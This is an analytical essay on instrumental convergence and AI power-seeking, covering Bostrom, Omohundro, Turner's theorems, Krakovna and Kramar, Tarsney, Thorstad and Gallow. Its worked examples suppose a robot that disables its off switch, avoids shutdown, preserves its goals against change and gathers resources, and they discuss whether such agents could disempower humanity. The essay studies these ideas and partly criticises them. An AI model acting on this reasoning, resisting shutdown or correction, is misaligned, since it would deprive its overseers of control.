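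Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complex goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose.

Orthogonality makes an advanced machine harder to predict, because nobody can infer kindness or curiosity from its intelligence. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis restores some predictability. It holds that certain intermediate goals would raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such intermediate goals.

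Self-preservation helps an agent achieve a goal that extends into the future, but software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. For such agents, Bostrom considers preserving the goal more fundamental than survival.

Bostrom calls keeping one's final goals **goal-content integrity**. Philosophers dispute whether agents have a reason to do this, and Bostrom lists cases in which an agent might change its goals. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others inspect the change, so that they will trade with it. It may also change its goals because other agents want it to have different ones, or because it has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. Omohundro adds that an agent may change its goals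 under duress, as when a criminal system accepts law-abiding goals to avoid prison.

**Cognitive enhancement** improves an agent's decisions, though only some improvements are worth having. In formal models, the value of information is the expected utility of deciding with it minus that of deciding without it. This is never negative, but it is zero if the information could not change any decision. An agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an organism that cuts back on thinking. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. He expects the drive towards enhancement to be strongest in an agent that has nearly unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence.

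**Technological perfection** means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into what the agent values. Its worth depends on who is judging. The Luddite weavers, for example, may have had good reason to oppose mechanised looms that made their skills obsolete. Even an agent with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it would take too many resources, have no use or threaten the agent's stability.

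Bostrom's last value is **resource acquisition**. He argues that an agent could always put spare resources into more computing or better defences, even if it cared only about its home planet. Expansion would take little effort with self-copying space probes, since one successful launch could start it. But an agent without such technology may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, and one that arrives after its competitors may find nothing left to take. Bostrom also admits that nobody fully understands how the possible presence of other powerful agents would change these calculations.

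Tarsney suggests that all the plausible items on such lists may be forms of power or ways of getting it. Many later writers discuss power directly, and some have proved theorems about when agents seek it.

### Predicting the means without knowing the goal

Bostrom describes three ways to predict a machine's behaviour. Observers can sometimes predict it from what the designers intended or, if the machine is a copy of a human brain, from what that person wanted. The third way is to use convergent reasons, which are reasons for action that agents share even when their goals differ. This is the only one of the three that someone who knows almost nothing about the machine's goal can use. Bostrom thinks it is more reliable for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice the reasons they have.

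On Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a machine that might want to make paperclips, make diamonds, keep a button pressed for as long as possible or fill the galaxy with happy people. These outcomes have little in common, but moving matter and energy efficiently would help with all of them. An observer can therefore predict that the machine will do so without knowing which goal it has.

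The account also sketches a test that treats every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language as a utility function, then discards those that would be impractical to compute or pursue. A type of strategy counts as convergent if the best available plan seems to be of that type for at least 90% of the remaining functions. Yudkowsky chose 90% arbitrarily and relies on judgement to decide which plans are best, so the test clarifies the claim but does not prove it.

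A small calculation shows how such a forecast depends on the mix of possible goals. Suppose an observer gives a machine a 50% chance of wanting digits of pi, a 30% chance of wanting paperclips and a 20% chance of wanting to deliver some milk quickly. She thinks it would seek more computers with probability 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05 respectively. Her overall forecast is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.755.

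She can be fairly confident without knowing the goal, but she still needs some idea of which goals are likely. If she had instead given the milk goal a 70% chance, the pi goal 20% and the paperclip goal 10%, the forecast would have been only 0.315.

The forecast also has to be general. A spectator may be confident that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, will win without being able to guess its next move. Similarly, Yudkowsky expects to be able to predict that a superintelligent machine will gather resources, but not how it will do so.

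An objective that leaves things out also strengthens the argument, because it gives the robot no reason to avoid harming those things.

### The premises

Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning depends on five premises about an agent and a proposed means:

1. The agent plans, choosing actions by predicting what they will lead to.
2. Its goal extends over enough time for the means to pay off.
3. The means would help it achieve the goal.
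4. The costs and risks of getting the means are low compared with the benefit.
5. Nothing in the goal forbids or penalises the means.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) argues that the premise about planning does not apply to chess programs, because a chess program's goal has meaning only inside its search space. The program searches only sequences of moves, so its search cannot include guarding a power cable. This is a good objection for programs of that kind, but Omohundro's robot also models the room it is in. Arbital adds that a machine must understand that it is a program that performs better on more computers, unless trial and error has taught it to act as if it understood this. In 2016 Arbital considered machine learning systems far from showing this sort of reasoning. A later version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*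 (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about such things as its own architecture and training. This result shows that GPT-4 has such knowledge, but not that it uses the knowledge to plan.

Ngo and colleagues agree with LeCun on the premise about time when the goal is a single coffee, but they are more concerned about "broadly-scoped goals", which apply over long periods, on large scales or across many tasks.

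The premise that resources are useful for nearly any goal is easiest to defend when having a little more always helps. Arbital's condition is that for every plan there is a better one that uses one more joule of energy. This can hold even for a machine whose only goal is to have a button pressed. If its current plan has a 99.9% chance of success, it might reach 99.99% by using another star's worth of energy on repairs and defences.

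Many of Bostrom's exceptions are cases where pursuing a resource would mean giving up too much. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow, like Sharadin, distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He says he won't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get rich with much less time and effort. Gallow answers that what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. He is right that agents can differ in how much they mind effort. Still, if an agent has a single goal that gives no weight to effort, the only drawback of making an effort is whatever progress towards the goal it gives up by doing so.

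An agent's goal can also rule out a means that would help with almost every other goal. Someone who treasures a particular oak will not cut it down for timber, however useful the timber would be. Arbital therefore treats convergence as a claim about most possible goals, and a designer could build a particular machine to be an exception. Omohundro recommends doing this by adding terms for other people's interests to the machine's utility function.

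### A quart of milk

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The agent has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because doing so would only make its owner wait longer for the milk.

Suppose utility is 100 minus the number of minutes until the milk arrives, or 0 if the milk takes more than 100 minutes or never arrives. The trip takes 20 minutes, so leaving at once gives a utility of 80. The robot could first spend 40 minutes getting faster wheels, which would shorten the trip to 10 minutes. The milk would arrive after 50 minutes, for a utility of 50. But if the owner wanted milk every morning, the robot would lose 30 on the first day and gain 10 on each later day. It would be ahead from the fifth day on, so the wheels would be worth getting.

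The short deadline weakens self-protection less. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, leaving at once has an expected utility of 0.9 × 80 = 72. Disabling the switch before leaving takes one minute and gives 79. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even though it needs to survive for only 21 minutes.

It may also matter whether the robot can be sure it has finished. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them and then build equipment to check the count, as long as each check slightly raised its confidence and it had nothing better to do. The milk robot has no reason to keep checking after the hundredth minute, because nothing it does then can change its utility. If even very late milk were worth something, it might keep checking that the carton had arrived.

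Arbital itself makes an exception for resource acquisition, but only if the agent's utility function penalises its impact on the world and its goals can be satisfied with limited effort in a limited region of space and time. Arbital expects designers to have to work for both restrictions. Ngo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that training will supply a time limit by itself, because "follow instructions" may be simpler for a system to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". A robot trained only on short trips for milk might therefore learn a goal with no deadline, and its designers might not notice until it had more time than a trip required.

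## The view that power-seeking is a statistical tendency across unknown goals

Yudkowsky's test for convergence relied on judgement about which plans are best. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced that judgement with a proof. They fixed an environment, let the goal vary, and compared how many goals make each action the best. The agent in their theorems has a complete goal, which is partly specified only in the sense that an observer doesn't know what it is.

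### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues describe the environment as a Markov decision process with a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which fixes the probability of each next state. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. A policy assigns an action to each state, and V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns starting from state s.

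Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because handcuffs get in the way of most goals. Turner and colleagues turn this idea into a formula by averaging the best achievable total over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

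Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the coffee robot is off for good, it stays in one state forever, and that state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. From the hall, the robot can settle either at the charger or by the door, and it will choose whichever has the higher reward. The higher of two draws averages 2/3, so the hall has a POWER of 2/3. One action is more power-seeking than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average.

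These numbers depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every function rewarded only being off, the off state would have more POWER than any other. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that the hall gives more power for *most* goals, without choosing one distribution as the right one.

### Two thirds of goals

At closing time the robot can either switch itself off for good or go to the hall, where it can settle at the charger or by the door. Suppose it does not discount future reward (γ = 1), so only its long-run average reward matters and the reward it gets while passing through the hall has no effect.

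There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so the robot should switch itself off in those. In the other four, either the charger or the door has the highest reward, so the robot should go to the hall. Going to the hall is therefore best for two thirds of the goals. The share is the same for any three different numbers, and for any probability distribution over rewards that favours no state in advance, because each final state is then equally likely to be the best one. If the hall led to 99 places instead of two, the share would be 99%.

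This share happens to equal the hall's POWER, but they measure different things, since doubling every reward would double the POWER and leave the share at two thirds. The share depends on how much the robot values later rewards. With γ = 0, the robot would compare only the next states, off and the hall, and each would be better for half of the goals.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They say a comparison holds for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the reverse. They compare this to a vote that one side can't lose. This standard is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since a tie also satisfies it. They also point out that it counts all rearrangements equally, although some may be more likely than others in practice.

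### The symmetry the theorem needs

In the example, the robot's options in the hall include a copy of its option of being off, because relabelling the charger as "off" turns settling at the charger into being off. If being off is best for a goal, swapping the rewards of off and the charger produces a goal for which the hall is the better choice. Different goals remain different after the swap, so each goal that favours switching off is matched by a separate goal that favours the hall. The door can then add goals that favour the hall and have no match among those that favour switching off.

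The general theorem likewise requires that the options following one action contain a copy of the options following the other, under a relabelling that swaps pairs of states. This is hard to satisfy for agents that discount the future, because the copy must match whole paths step by step and the agent must have no other way to reach the states involved. This version doesn't apply to the robot, because its route through the hall has an extra step. For a completely patient agent, only the states or cycles in which it ends up have to match, so many more environments meet the condition.

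Turner and colleagues apply the patient version to the video game Pac-Man. In their example, if the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game stays on one final screen. Other directions keep thousands of possible endings open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. The argument applies to shutdown whenever the model represents it as a single state that the agent can't leave.

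An action that leads to more POWER can be best for fewer goals. Suppose the robot is in a lift that opens onto both a landing and the office. It could settle on the landing, in the office or in the kitchen. From the landing it can reach all three, but from the office it can reach only the office and the kitchen. With γ = 1, the landing has a POWER of 3/4 and the office has 2/3, because the landing's extra option raises the average across goals. But for two thirds of goals, the best place is the office or the kitchen, and passing through the landing wastes a step. Going to the landing is best only for the other third, where the robot does best by settling there. Turner and colleagues prove the point with an environment that gives these same four numbers, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats their proof.

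### Agents that are trained and not optimal

These theorems are about optimal policies, and learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. So they also define a version of POWER based on what an agent would actually do for each goal. In their example, one direction leads to two final states that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but reaching two of those requires the agent to discover a single right action among an astronomical number. With the uniform rewards used above, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that has found only the three easy final states has 3/4, and one that knows all five has 5/6. The agent that knows three gains more power by going in the first direction, while the agent that knows all five gains more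 by going in the other.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with retargetability, a property that concerns how a system's choice changes when somebody rearranges its goal. Suppose that, for every goal that makes the system shut down, there are n rearrangements that make it stay on instead. Suppose also that these rearrangements never produce the same goal twice and always stay within the set of goals under consideration. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many goals make the system stay on as make it shut down. This holds even if the system plans badly, as long as its choices change with its goal in this way.

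Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, used this theorem to answer the objection that developers don't pick goals at random, because training rules many goals out. They consider only the "training-compatible" goals, meaning the reward functions for which everything the agent does in the training situations is optimal. For the CoinRun agent, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random.

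The agent then meets a new situation in which one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. None of the states it can reach from there occurred in training. Rearranging the rewards of those states therefore does not affect the agent's behaviour in training, so every rearranged goal remains compatible with training.

Suppose γ = 0.8 and the robot can go straight to the charger or the door and stay there. In this model the off state gives its reward only once, while a place where the robot stays gives its reward at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the reward. If the rewards are 10 for off, 1 for the charger and 1.5 for the door, shutting down yields 10, the charger 5 and the door 7.5, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the rewards of off and the charger, the charger yields 50 and off yields 1. If we swap off and the door instead, the door yields 50. Each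 goal that favours shutdown is therefore matched by two that don't, so at least two thirds of the compatible goals in each orbit keep the robot on. With n such places the share is at least n/(n + 1), and more places qualify as γ rises.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, and that the new situation is cut off from everything seen in training. They also assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those compatible with its training, which seems to me the most demanding assumption.

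It treats the reward of each unseen state as unrelated to anything the agent learned. On this assumption, a robot that switched itself off on request in a hundred training rooms would apply nothing it learned there to the next room.

### Tarsney's random agent

Both sets of theorems use reward functions that add up rewards over time. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, which don't require that assumption. A tree contains points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and a finite set of at least three final outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls the resulting set of probabilities a lottery. The relevant feature of any position in the tree is the set of lotteries the agent can still obtain from it.

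His random agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- **Symmetry.** Swapping the utilities of different outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- **Regularity.** Every region of possible utility functions that has any volume has some probability.
- **Non-uniformity.** The agent has zero probability of valuing all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goal.

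If two options are equally good, the agent chooses between them at random. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or follow any particular curve, because not knowing the goal wouldn't justify either assumption.

He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose the agent must choose between two positions, and some ranking places the first above the second. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each of these relations must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

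### Four ways to have more power

The simplest ranking is inclusion, where one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that this ranking is strictly convergent. The agent can never do better in the smaller position, because its best lottery there is also available in the larger one. It therefore either prefers the larger position or is indifferent and chooses at random. Some goals strictly favour the larger position because of the extra lotteries it offers. Agents can randomise between strategies, so each position's set of lotteries is convex, and a flat surface can separate any extra lottery from the smaller set. That surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different utility functions rank it the same way, and by regularity this group of functions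 has positive probability, so the agent is more likely to choose the larger position than the smaller one.

Survival often fits this description. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery left, and it could usually have obtained nearly the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Suppose the robot could still reach the "off" outcome after going to the hall. It would then strictly prefer the hall for two thirds of goals and be indifferent for the rest. If it breaks ties at random, it would go to the hall with probability 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6.

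Absolute convergence requires more, because the best lottery might be in both sets. Tarsney's second ranking, interiority, requires the smaller set to lie inside the larger one without touching its edge. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes can then improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, while staying within the larger set. It therefore chooses the larger position with probability 1.

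For example, suppose that if the robot is off, either coffee, post or a clean floor will come about by other means, each with probability 1/3. If the robot stays on, it can move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. If coffee is worth 1, post 0.5 and a clean floor 0, being off has an expected utility of 0.5 and staying on has 0.6. A different goal would change the size of the gain, but there would always be one. The robot would accept a risk of the worst outcome to stay on, as long as the risk was below 1/6, since (1 − 1/6) × 0.6 = 0.5.

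Gallow has objected that power is trivially useful on some definitions. Tarsney grants that his first two proofs are elementary, but replies that they show what agents will give up or risk for power. The proofs also cover information, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore it and so keeps every lottery it had. Money, energy and computing power satisfy the interiority definition if they help with every goal, though Tarsney admits that this is quite an idealisation. The greater difficulty is that real choices rarely satisfy either definition, because nearly every action closes off something that another would leave open.

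His third ranking, permuted inclusion, avoids this by ignoring which outcomes are involved. One position gives more power than another if it would include the other's lotteries after the outcomes were relabelled. The choice between the hall and switching off is of this kind. But this ranking is only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down offers a choice between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the "up" lottery into one of the two "down" lotteries, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, an agent with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery gives no agent that would otherwise go up a reason to go down. His fourth ranking restores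 strict convergence by requiring the relabelled set to lie strictly inside the larger one.

### Where power stops ranking options

None of these rankings covers every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking could. His proof uses two kinds of control. Suppose again that the outcomes are coffee, post and a clean floor. In position A, the robot can rule out one outcome and leave the other two equally likely. In position B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each.

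| Goal | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A to prevent the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses B to promote the one good outcome. A distribution can satisfy all three of Tarsney's conditions and still consist almost entirely of one kind of goal. The probability of choosing A can therefore be close to 1 or close to 0, and an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal would need to know whether such agents tend to be easy to please to tell which.

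The disagreement disappears if a third position offers absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents can then reach the maximum utility of 1. The prediction also holds approximately for nearly absolute power, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility. How much an agent would risk still depends on what it already has. In position B, the agent that is hard to please would accept a gamble for absolute power with up to a 40% chance of ending with nothing. The easily pleased agent in position A would accept no risk, since it already has everything it wants.

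Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't come close to that much power and seeking more requires sacrifices. So the theorems become more useful for prediction as the assumed agent becomes more capable, but we also have less experience to check those predictions against.

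### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents will pursue some goal far enough to disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically. Power in their sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent might seek it to save the whales. An agent that values being off can even seek power in this sense by shutting itself down.

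Turner and colleagues offer the stronger thesis, that the tendency to avoid shutdown extends to gathering resources at others' expense, only as a conjecture. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power takes it from others. Tarsney suggests part of an answer. He imagines friends ordering pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so that each has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. A robot that disables its off switch takes a power away from its owner in this sense. That is much less than disempowering humanity, and no theorem here shows that one leads to the other.

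Thorstad also finds it odd that the imagined agents are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet are modelled as simple reward maximisers with no grasp of why they shouldn't. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into advanced agents, so that their theorem would apply to those agents too. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved. Tarsney's version is less open to the complaint about simplicity, because a utility function over outcomes can represent subtle concerns, including moral ones, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that the agents lack moral understanding. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. But people who train an agent on human moral judgements do know something about its preferences.

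Another objection concerns how the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. In the closing-time example, suppose Dreamland has 98 states in which the robot could settle, while the hall still leads to two places. If no state is favoured in advance, the best one is in Dreamland for 98% of goals. Either most agents would go there, in which case designers have an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to agents' goals.

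A defender can reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If they all have the same value, they count as one outcome, and the share of goals that favour the hall returns to two thirds. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but he points out that it requires someone to decide which states count as different under the goal, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge. The reply is clearly right for a robot whose goal is to deliver coffee, since there is no coffee in Dreamland, but we know that only because we know the robot's goal.

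In his 2026 paper, Thorstad presses the objection that I find hardest to answer on the theorems' own terms.

An agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. A man might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a value function that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had that value function. Adding blackmail and murder to his possible actions increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a robot whose goal ranks being off highest will switch itself off, even though most rearrangements of that goal would keep it on.

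Rearrangements of a goal matter only if training could easily have produced them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but argue that it may still be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar make a better argument, that the training rewards don't distinguish between a goal and its rearrangements in situations unlike any in training, so trying to specify good rewards is not enough. Whether the trained system still distinguishes between them depends on how it generalises, which Krakovna and Kramar leave out by assuming that its goal is chosen at random.

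The closing-time example shows how much depends on this. Suppose training has a 90% chance of producing a robot that ranks being off highest at closing time, and otherwise leaves its ranking to chance. The probability that it goes to the hall is then 0.1 × 2/3, or about 7%, compared with 67% if training has no influence on the ranking. The two thirds comes from the theorems, but the 90% has to come from evidence about how training works.

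## The view that ignorance of the goal supports only weak predictions

The forecast that two thirds of goals would send the robot to the hall at closing time was made without favouring any final state in advance. Gallow starts from similar ignorance in *Instrumental Divergence*, published in 2024, and concludes that it gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. He grants that such an agent will have desires and that, unless somebody designs them carefully, observers should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires, although he thinks it fair to doubt both points. He finds only three tendencies that hold without knowledge of the goal. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later, and towards keeping the desires it has, which is the only one of the three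 on Bostrom's list.

### Having power and pursuing it

Gallow splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The *convergent instrumental value thesis* is that power, technology and resources would probably be useful for the agent to have. The *instrumental convergence thesis* proper is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Predicting what the agent will do requires the second claim.

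The claim about usefulness is true by definition if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively with no downside, since more of that is useful to any agent. Birthday candles with no downside are also useful to any agent, yet nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. The claim is no longer trivial if power means having more options, but it may then be false, because more options take longer to consider and having many more than one's neighbours can attract resentment. Gallow also distrusts the common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to gather resources, because speakers can defend it as a claim about usefulness and then draw conclusions that require the claim about pursuit.

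His own test for convergence is easy to pass. An act counts as convergent if observers who know nothing about the agent's desires should give it a better than 1/n chance, where n is the number of acts the agent can choose from. With four acts available, one with a 26% chance would pass, even though the agent would probably do something else.

### Drawing desires at random

Like Williams, Gallow represents desires with a function that assigns a number to every *world*, meaning a complete way history might go. The observer doesn't know which function the agent has and can only assign probabilities to the possibilities. Gallow places three conditions on these probabilities. First, the observer expects every world to satisfy the agent equally well. Second, any world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by that amount. Third, learning how much the agent wants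 some worlds gives the observer no information about how much it wants the others.

The predictions depend heavily on how detailed the worlds are. Suppose a robot is using a vending machine with three buttons, one for coffee, one for tea and one that dispenses either drink at random. If worlds record only the drink, the random button can never be better than both of the others, because the robot can get its preferred drink for certain. Gallow calls this a small-world decision, since different acts can lead to the same world. In a grand-world decision, worlds also record which act the agent took, so a robot that likes surprises may do best with the random button.

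He proves that in a grand-world decision, every available act is uniquely best for infinitely many possible desires. He considers grand-world decisions the right model for real agents. A machine that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to interrupt its work to turn people's atoms into computers, and the model should leave that possibility open.

His central result is that random desires are as likely to favour one act as another, whatever the acts are. For example, an agent that must either seize a power station or count sheep is equally likely to prefer either. This is because the difference between two acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of the agent's desires for individual worlds, measured from their common expectation. Each desire is independent and as likely to lie above the expectation as below it, so the sum is as likely to be positive as negative.

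With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others to be best, but in a one-off grand-world decision among n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance. This is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. If one of three acts leaves so much to chance that its expected utility is almost sure to be average, it will be best only if both of the others turn out below average, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2. Since each of the three has at least a 25% chance, none can have more than 50%. The minimum soon becomes negligible as the number of acts grows, and is about 0.2% for ten.

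### Acts that leave less to chance

To find out which acts do better than 1/n, Gallow adds the assumption that the agent's desire for each world comes from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. From the observer's point of view, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then

σ × √(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability of world W if the agent performs the act. The square root equals 1 if the act leads to a single world for certain, and it shrinks as the act spreads its probability over more worlds.

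Suppose the robot can switch itself off, tidy the storeroom or go out into the street. Each act has a different number of possible outcomes, all equally likely, and no two acts share an outcome. With σ = 1, the chances are as follows.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Standard deviation of expected utility | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 1.00 | 38% |
| Tidy the storeroom | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
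| Go out into the street | 4 | 0.50 | 29% |

Gallow's own three-act illustration has the same percentages. An average of four random numbers is seldom extreme, and an option usually needs an extreme value to beat two others. For the same reason, the predictable option is also the most likely to be the worst, again with a 38% chance.

In this example the tendency favours shutdown, so it is clearly different from a drive towards power. Gallow also doubts that it favours most of the means on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance, because an agent can't foresee what its cleverer self will choose. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent running may also leave more to chance than shutting it down.

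When Gallow posted a draft of the paper on the forum LessWrong in 2023, a reader suggested that this tendency would favour eliminating other agents, because the world would be more predictable without them. Gallow replied that the attempt might be unpredictable even if the aftermath were predictable, since it would depend on how people responded. He also stresses that the tendency is slight. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to choose it.

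### Acts that allow more choices

The tendency to keep more choices open appears when an agent chooses several times in a row. In a game that Gallow describes, the agent can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day. Suppose there are ten prizes and the observer has the same probabilities for how much the agent wants each of them. The first prize then has a 10% chance of being the one the agent wants most, so there is a 90% chance that the agent waits on the first day. The agent is as likely to prefer the first prize to any particular later one as the reverse, but it takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all nine others.

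Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make such a series of choices. A *resolute* chooser picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* chooser works out what it will choose later and takes that as given when deciding what to do now. Both usually wait in the prize game. The resolute chooser does so because nine of its ten plans begin with waiting, and the sophisticated chooser does so because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

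The two can also behave differently. In a case Gallow calls Pay for Ignorance, an agent wants only paperclips. At the end, it can hand over one paperclip or keep it. An infallible predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over, and none otherwise. Before making this choice, the agent may give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

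The resolute agent refuses to give up the 90 paperclips, hands over one at the end as planned, and finishes with 99. The sophisticated agent expects that after hearing the prediction it would see no reason to hand anything over, so the predictor would have given it nothing. If it stays ignorant of the prediction, handing over a paperclip will still be evidence that it received the 100. It therefore gives up the 90 to stay ignorant and finishes with 9. An agent that can bind its later self in advance behaves like the resolute one.

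A bias towards having more choices is different from a bias towards survival, as another of Gallow's games shows. The agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With only one round, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer playing as staying safe. With two rounds, and desires for each outcome drawn from the same bell curve, the agent has about a 64% chance of pulling the trigger in the first round, because surviving gives it another choice.

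Gallow expects a resolute agent to gamble more often than a sophisticated one, but he assumes here that a resolute agent is equally likely to adopt any plan. If both agents maximise expected utility with a fixed goal and nobody is predicting their choices, they play this game in the same way, so the 64% figure applies to both.

He is similarly cautious about whether the tendency towards more choices would lead an agent to eliminate people. People might threaten its survival and so its later choices. But other deliberating agents also tend to give it more decisions to make, so a future without them might offer fewer choices.

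### How this differs from the statistical view

None of this contradicts the two-thirds figure for closing time, since two of the robot's three complete plans began with going to the hall.

The two views differ when one set of options includes the other. In Tarsney's version, the robot can go to the hall and still reach the "off" outcome, so no goal gives it a reason to switch off at once. If it breaks ties at random, it goes to the hall with a probability of 5/6. But if outcomes record the route, being off after visiting the hall differs from being off straight away. The robot then reaches three of the four outcomes through the hall, so the probability falls to 3/4, and a quarter of goals give it a positive reason to switch off at once. When outcomes record every act, one act's outcomes can't be a subset of another's, so Tarsney's proof about inclusion no longer applies. A comparison based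 on relabelled outcomes can still apply, as it does in the prize game.

Whether outcomes should include so much detail depends on what agents care about. People who send a robot for coffee don't usually give it preferences about corridors. But in Gallow's random draw, desires for different worlds are independent and vary continuously, so the probability that an agent wants two worlds equally is zero. The draw therefore has no chance of producing a robot that cares only whether the coffee arrives, or a machine that cares only how many paperclips exist.

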